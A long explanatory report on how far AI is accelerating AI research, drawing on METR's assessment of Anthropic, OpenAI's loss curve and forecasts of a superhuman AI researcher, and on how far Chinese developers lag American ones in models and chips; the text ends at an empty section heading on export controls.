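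METR's reasons for the 80% are secret because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. That reason is believable in a race, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic's private estimate was at least similar to its public one. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2, while in the private version it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

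### A one-off gain or a feedback loop?

A good rival explanation for the doubling starts from an earlier acceleration that Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, measured across the industry. The best score of any developer grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. During the later period, reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

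In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the earlier acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, at different times, so the industry did not end up at four times its old pace. On this account, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from RL later than OpenAI did, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

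If nostalgebraist is right, a new training method has raised the pace once and will not keep raising it. METR partly agrees, since it also thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. But METR disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, and it relies on evidence that outsiders can't check.

Epoch AI's other results fit the RL explanation fairly well. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for acceleration. Three showed it, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, fit a single straight line best, which suggests a steady pace. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. If AI had been speeding up all research, WeirdML V2 scores should have sped up somewhat too. But Epoch AI ran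 the test before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became much faster.

### What OpenAI's loss curve adds

OpenAI has published a very different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this score for the company's models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

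*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to data from 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

That doesn't mean OpenAI's research runs at seven times normal speed, because loss leaves out everything a model learns from RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model, and finds about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved throughout those years, just not in pretraining. The slow line is therefore a poor baseline for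 normal progress, and dividing by it makes the recent change look larger.

LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a mundane cause for the drop in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used its backlog of ideas, along with computing capacity it hadn't been able to use well before, for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. A backlog runs out, so if loss is still falling this fast in a year, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

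The drop may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, but doubts it himself. OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this difference, that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

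Anthropic has now released its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and its loss has also fallen over time. Until more companies release theirs, the loss data are better evidence that pretraining has revived at OpenAI than that AI caused the revival.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster they would need to work. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment of Anthropic.

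Models improve because their software gets better and because companies train them with more compute. Suppose software used to contribute growth of *s* and compute growth of *c*. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to grow at 2*s* + *c*. That is three times its old rate if the two contributed equally, or two and a half times if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

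Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, which is far more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

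Anthropic staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats this as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

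Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why even a fourfold gain would be surprising. Taken literally, such a gain would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

Another estimate comes from how much code engineers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) calculated what the increase would mean for researchers' output if the code were as good and as concise as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in the way economists usually assume, their output would rise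 by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight). The true figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

Surveys outside Anthropic give smaller numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI made them about three times faster but raised the *value* of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. A controlled experiment would be better evidence than any of this, and METR began one in August 2025, in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without. By February, METR (2026) considered the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and declined to take part. Those were probably the people AI helped most, so the experiment would have understated the benefit.

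Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one do agree, but neither is precise enough for the agreement to count for much.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers who think ten times faster still have to share the same chips. METR reported that no bottleneck in compute, data or anything else was holding Anthropic back, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Even if METR is right, a constraint that hardly matters at twice normal speed could matter a great deal at 17 times normal speed.

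The table gives illustrative figures that extend Cotra's first two steps to higher speeds. It assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate and that software used to contribute one to two times as much as compute. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise the last column further.

| Speed multiplier | Required speed-up in software progress | Required speed-up in research labour |
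|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 5 | 7 to 9 times | 49 to 81 times |
| 10 | 15 to 19 times | 210 to 360 times |
| 17 | 25 to 33 times | 625 to 1,090 times |

On these assumptions, raising the multiplier from 2 to 17 takes roughly a hundred times more research labour. The result depends heavily on how important compute is. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, a multiplier of 17 would require labour to speed up by only 100 to 150 times. Aschenbrenner was more pessimistic in one respect, since he expected a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold.

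The main reply is that AI can get more out of each experiment, by choosing better ones and catching bugs before they waste a run. Suppose AI made the same compute ten times as productive, the top of the range that Aschenbrenner heard from colleagues at AI labs. Under the square-root rule, software progress would then be a little over three times as fast.

If research labour also ran ten times as fast, the two gains together would speed up software progress tenfold. A tenfold speedup is enough for a multiplier of about 5.5 to 7, but a multiplier of 17 would need a speedup of 25 to 33 times.

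AI can also reduce the computing time that experiments need. Anthropic regularly gives its models the code for training a small AI and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. But a skilled person can make the same code four times as fast within a working day, so it starts out far from efficient. Experts have already spent years improving companies' real training code, so there is probably much less left to gain.

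### Training runs, data and checking

gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A three-week lead would end long before the leader finished one. Progress at 17 times normal speed would therefore have to come from faster methods, such as more RL on an existing model or better tools for using it.

Better algorithms could shorten training runs. Suppose training becomes 14 times as efficient. A company could then train in one week a model that would once have taken 14, or spend 14 weeks training a much better one, but it couldn't use the full gain for both. Very fast progress would require efficiency to improve quickly enough to allow shorter runs and better models at once.

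Data limits progress less on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because a model can generate its own practice problems and learn from the results. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on such tasks. Choosing a research direction is harder to practise because it may take months to learn whether a choice was right. Anthropic accepts that scaling up compute and data might never give models the judgement of a great researcher, although it thinks progress is unlikely to stall in this way.

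Some signs suggest that models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researchers' choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The test favoured the models because Anthropic had picked moments when people had chosen badly.

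Somebody also has to check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already uses an automated reviewer to check every change. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That rate is impressive because expert engineers had missed these bugs, but most of them would still have got through.

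Research results can take even more resources to check. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If small experiments can mislead like this, a company has to repeat the promising ones at a larger scale, and runs into the shortage of compute again.

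If people still had to do even 5% of the original work at the old speed, labour could speed up by at most 20 times, however fast the AI was. For the 625-fold speed-up at the bottom of the table's range, people's share of an original eight-hour day would have to shrink to about 46 seconds. On Cotra's assumptions, then, a multiplier of 17 requires something very close to full RSI. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon be able to.

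### What the forecasters expect

Whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation depends on *r*. Forethought's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a quick fade and an explosion. Nobody has observed *r* with a fixed stock of chips, because the leading companies have never had to improve their software under that constraint.

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Both estimates are conditional on AI having already taken over AI research. For a three-week lag to equal a year of progress at the earlier pace, research would have to move about 17 times as fast. Ten years of progress in one year averages only ten times the earlier pace, but it could include a burst of a few weeks at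 17 times or more. The 20% estimate is therefore the better guide to whether a three-week lag could ever matter that much.

The AI Futures Project tries to predict when that takeover will happen by forecasting the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI so good that a company would rather have only that AI than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a SAR would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

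They changed their minds because their model had done badly. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 at under 4%. The estimated speed-up was also five months ahead of the fictional schedule in *AI 2027*. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

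For the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising research speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
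| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Several of the methods draw on data from the same company, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. To get the February date, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7, and such futures had been rare even in the most aggressive version of the model. If the true figure is 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, they kept the wrong ones. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its forecasts became slower.

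Still, their earlier forecasts were too slow, and so was Greenblatt's. Anyone who expects the new ones to be too fast should be able to explain why the error would now go the other way. nostalgebraist's explanation is that the forecasters have mistaken a one-off gain from RL for a feedback loop.

### From 2 to 17

By a disputed estimate for one company, AI has so far sped up AI progress to about 1.7 times its normal rate. Reaching 17 times the normal rate would take another tenfold increase. Measured in doublings, the speedup so far is about a fifth of the way there, and the rest is extrapolation. If a lead had to be worth more than a year of progress to be decisive, the speedup would have to be greater still.

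How long the rest would take depends on how one extrapolates from very few data points. Suppose the AI-driven multiplier was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If it keeps growing by the same proportion every six months, it will reach 17 in early 2030. One could equally extrapolate the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1), which grew three and a half times, from 0.2 to 0.7. If that growth continues, the multiplier will reach 17 in early 2028. Cotra has a faster extrapolation than either, in which the acceleration compounds and produces superintelligence within a year. If nostalgebraist is right, there may be no trend to extrapolate.

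The first two curves will be hard to tell apart for a while. In May 2027, the first gives a multiplier of about 2.4 and the second about 3.5, a difference that could easily fall within an error range as wide as METR's. By November 2027, the multipliers are about 3.4 and 9.6.

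## How far Chinese developers are behind

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary because the lag depends heavily on which tests are used to calculate it. Lags of a few weeks are found mostly between the leading American companies.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI calculates the lag from its ECI scores. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds how long it has been since the best US model was no better. Scores within a point of each other count as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. That was the longest lag from 2023 through 2025. The shortest was four months, and the average was seven.

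With this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release, when most people ask about the lag, will therefore be unusually low.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best US models are not, so the lag between open and closed models is a reasonable substitute for the lag between the two countries. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI used a lenient test, counting an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. The average lag was six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

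The difference in scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. Open models were eight ECI points behind on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

### Public and secret tests

Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and wrote in its technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that the model was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

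CAISI uses a method from exam marking to give each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit which models got which questions right. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260. With that lead, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of correctly answering a question that V4 has a 50% chance of getting right.

The table gives some of the results behind these scores. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a little over two months before V4.

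| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition maths) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Secret | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 scores about as well as Opus 4.6 on the two public tests and much worse on the others. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train on similar problems to raise the score. Both are harder when the questions are secret. CAISI also committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report.

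But The Decoder, a technology news site, thinks CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's graph shows China falling further behind, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant gap.

But the difference between public and private tests also appears outside government. *How far behind are open models?* compares when closed and open models first reached given scores on 17 benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later. In the latest data, from the first half of 2026, open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

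The estimate of eight to ten months may overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use an outside hosting company instead of the Chinese developer's own service, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could inflate its models' scores. Even so, private tests are probably a better guide than public ones to how a model would do at research, because a developer can't prepare a model for questions it hasn't seen.

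### The dispute over Kimi K3

The idea that China was only weeks behind gained the most support on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for seven days and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 37. If K3 had really matched both, the lag would have been between one and five weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the lag at a couple of weeks and cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, "China has caught up in frontier AI".

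Moonshot itself said that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. In the results Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Two thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the benchmarks and that this somewhat reduced its general ability, though he works for Anthropic, one of Moonshot's competitors.

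K3's results on outside tests varied widely. The Decoder reports that it came first on a benchmark in which people judge web pages built by different models. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are combined. scaling01 found that K3 was only five to seven weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The Artificial Analysis index uses fixed weights and gives more than half the weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems.

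That preliminary score could be off by a few points. But even at the top of the score's 90% range, K3 would have been about level with GPT-5.5, which was then 12 weeks old. The five-to-seven-week figure comes from the Artificial Analysis index as it stood before October's harder tests.

The British and American governments published a joint test of K3 a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them, on average, into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program, while K3 turned none into such an attack. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole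 attack once in ten attempts, but the two most reliable publicly released models had done so six and seven times.

In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire interprets these results as a lag of about six months in hacking, and he puts China six to eight months behind overall. The assessment itself doesn't convert the results into months.

McGuire's reading fits the evidence from slightly older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The most capable of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly seven months behind on long attacks that require planning. AI research probably resembles the long attacks more,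 so the longer lag may be more relevant here, although AISI tested fewer long attacks than short tasks.

### Estimates since the summer

The size of the gap is still unsettled, even with newer figures. In September, Mozilla reported that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the American lead at "six months or so" and attributed it largely to better access to chips. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) also quotes the other speaker, Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition. He agreed that the US had the better models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". People evidently use that phrase for a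 lag of several months as well as one of a few weeks.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. This percentage compares models' scores and doesn't measure how far behind Chinese developers are in time. Fortune (2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7% in March on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model was 39 points ahead, which on Arena's scale means winning about 56% of votes against the best Chinese model. But the percentage depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary.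 Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

### Looking forward from the best American model

The measured lags all give the age of the American models that Chinese ones have now matched. The time China will take to match today's best American model matters more in a race, and it could be longer, especially if American progress has been speeding up.

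scaling01 estimated this forward-looking lag for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. If ECI trends continued, Moonshot would match it around 23 December and Zhipu around 31 December. Those are lags of 8.6 and 8.8 months, compared with about five months looking backward from K3.

Zhipu's founder made a similar prediction in June, when he told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model, then Fable 5, before the end of 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*). Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, with ECI scores of roughly 160 and 161, so if China matches them in the last days of December, it will be almost nine months behind the first American model at that level.

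The lag is even longer when counted from internal use. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If Moonshot matches it on 23 December, the lag from internal use will be ten months. scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the finished one. Chinese companies must also have unreleased models, so adding the full six weeks would overstate the lag. But scaling01 thinks that American companies spend longer on safety tests, which could hide about another month of their lead.

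### Weeks between American companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to one another than to any Chinese developer. The table uses Epoch AI's scores, and models within a point of each other again count as equal.

| ECI score | First company | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 153.5 | Google, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, 23 days later | Anthropic, 79 days later |
| About 156 | OpenAI, 5 February 2026 | Anthropic, the same day | Google, 14 days later |

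Anthropic then took the lead in April with Mythos Preview, so all three companies led at some point within five months. The scores have error margins of several points, so the exact order is doubtful. Based on its preliminary score, K3 reached the second of these levels about 23 weeks after OpenAI did.

The American companies aren't always this close to each other. When K3 came out, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, above every Google model, so for a while only two American companies were ahead of it. By November, Google was back within three points of first place.

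If a lead of a few weeks were decisive, it would first decide the race between American companies, because the American lead over China is already much longer. A six-month lead with research running at 1.7 times normal speed is worth about ten months of normal progress, if none of the leader's progress reaches the follower. A three-week lead would be worth as much only if research ran at nearly 15 times normal speed. The US and China would be a few weeks apart only if Chinese developers made up about five months or American developers lost that much of their lead.

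### Whether Chinese developers want self-improving AI

These lags would matter less if Chinese developers weren't trying to automate AI research. They now seem to take recursive self-improvement seriously, though a common view in late 2025 was that they doubted it. Zhipu is planning a self-training model, Tencent made public statements about self-improvement in 2026, and September's roadmap to self-improving AI, written by 35 Chinese researchers, treated it as a goal.

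In a Moonshot test that Clark describes, the company's K3 model wrote its own compiler, a program that turns researchers' code into instructions for AI chips. On the tasks Moonshot tried, the result was at least as fast as the standard tools. In another test, K3 worked without human help for 48 hours to design a chip to run a tiny AI model. Moonshot didn't say that it had used any of this work to train K3, so the tests show what K3 can do, but they aren't evidence that RSI is under way at Moonshot.

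K3 also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes fast code for AI chips. scaling01 points out that such code speeds up experiments as well as making finished models cheaper to run. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days, so the lag was about five weeks at most on one job that directly speeds up AI research.

But writing fast code is only part of AI research, and K3 did far worse at difficult mathematics. According to scaling01, it also uses more computation than American models to reason through a problem, so a company with the same number of chips would get less research out of it.

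Benchmarks also don't show how much research a company has handed over to its models. METR could estimate this for Anthropic only because it had access to the company's staff and internal data. Chinese companies could be further behind in RSI than their models' scores suggest if they started automating their research later, or closer if they rely on their models more heavily than American companies do.

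## Whether the follower can catch up

Chinese developers have fewer chips than their American rivals, which slows their research, but they can save work by copying some of what those rivals do. Whether their lag grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger.

### What extra chips are worth

Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026). Dan Wang puts it at about 7 to 1 in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency), and the compute shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) work out to just over 6 to 1.

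The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese lab, presumably because more companies and customers share the American total. He thinks this makes the US lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' AI is equally good.

The speed-up is less than 3.5-fold because research doesn't divide neatly among more workers. A lab that can test 350 ideas instead of 100 will start with the most promising 100, so the other 250 will usually be worth less. The gain shrinks further when workers duplicate each other's discoveries or have to wait for earlier results before running an experiment.

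Parrack's 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which implies that a lab would need about four times the compute to work twice as fast. This relationship is a judgement rather than a measurement. The same chips might make the lab 2.4 times as fast if research were a little easier to divide up, or only 1.5 times as fast if it were harder.

If the leader moves 1.9 times as fast as the follower, progress that takes the leader 6 months takes the follower 11.4 months, so the lag grows by 5.4 months. The table uses the same ratio for a follower that starts three weeks behind, copies nothing and never gets more chips.

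| Time the leader takes | Time the follower takes | Lag at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 11.4 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 6 months | 11.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 1 year | 22.8 months | 11.5 months |

After six months, only three weeks of the lag comes from the head start, and the rest comes from the difference in chips. If a Chinese lab somehow began an intelligence explosion three weeks before an American lab with 3.5 times its compute, the American lab would still overtake it a little over three weeks after its own start.

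The Chinese lag is not growing by almost 11 months for every year of American progress, though on this reasoning it already should be. It averaged seven months from 2023 through 2025. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, it was six months on the ECI, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

One explanation for the steady gap is that both countries have been adding chips. Suppose each doubles its compute every six months and China always has a quarter as much as the US. China then has as much compute as the US had a year earlier, so it stays a year behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly suggests, as a weak guess, that the gap between the two countries' models has held fairly steady because the gap in compute has.

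In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips hardly changes, and a lab with fewer chips takes longer over each step. The lag could then start to grow even though the ratio of chips stayed the same. A steady lag in the past is therefore weak evidence that the lag would stay steady during takeoff.

The other explanation is that the follower copies the leader. A follower working at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed makes about 53% of the leader's progress by itself, so it keeps up if it can copy the other 47%.

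### If China pools its chips

Parrack objects that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. Three Chinese labs, each with 1/3.5 of the leading American lab's compute, would together have 86% as much as that lab. By the square-root rule, the American lab's research would then be only about 8% faster. The United States would still have nine times as many chips, but most would belong to companies that compete with one another.

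China could probably find the chips for one large project. RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. It thinks the chip shortage hurts China less by ruling out such a project than by limiting how many approaches its companies can try, how many companies it can support and how widely it can offer AI services. If the Chinese government were willing to give up some of this breadth, it could concentrate its chips on research.

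It isn't clear that Beijing wants to pool its chips. Kyle Chan testified to Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for human-level AI as such, and mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, science and public services. Pooling would take chips away from those uses. The government could change its mind quickly if it thought an intelligence explosion had begun, but the chips would still be spread across different data centres and owners, with some in other countries.

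Pooling would also leave China with very little compute for anything else. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, a Chinese project that used half of China's compute would leave China with 0.5. If one American lab matched that project, the United States would have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much, which is Parrack's figure. If three American labs each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15.

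### Where China gets its chips

China's chip industry is much further behind than its AI models are. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Anthropic cites a similar estimate, that Huawei's total will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

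China is less short of electricity and buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. These counts include data centres unrelated to AI, and published estimates of the Chinese total differ by a factor of 15.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has plenty of power but not enough good chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a November analysis for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the site's computing capacity. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, with up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until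 at least 2028.

This comparison shows how few Chinese chips are in one place, which matters for very large training runs. It doesn't give the ratio between the two countries or between any two AI labs, because Colossus 2 is a single site.

Huawei's chips are good enough for some important work, though. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. A company that serves its customers on Huawei chips can save its Nvidia chips for training. Running many automated AI researchers is also more like serving customers than training a model, so such chips could become more useful as research is automated.

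China doesn't have enough AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has shelved overseas sales of its AI chips because it can't meet demand at home. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and export controls keep those machines out of China. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects Chinese chipmaking to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which it considers the crucial period for an intelligence explosion.

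If China had only Huawei's chips, its disadvantage would be much larger than 9 to 1. It makes up part of the difference with foreign chips that it buys under licence, smuggles in or rents in other countries. Chinese companies are renting foreign compute equivalent to 1 million Nvidia H100 chips this year, a figure projected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by the Russian site ServerNews. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR.

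### What export controls can change

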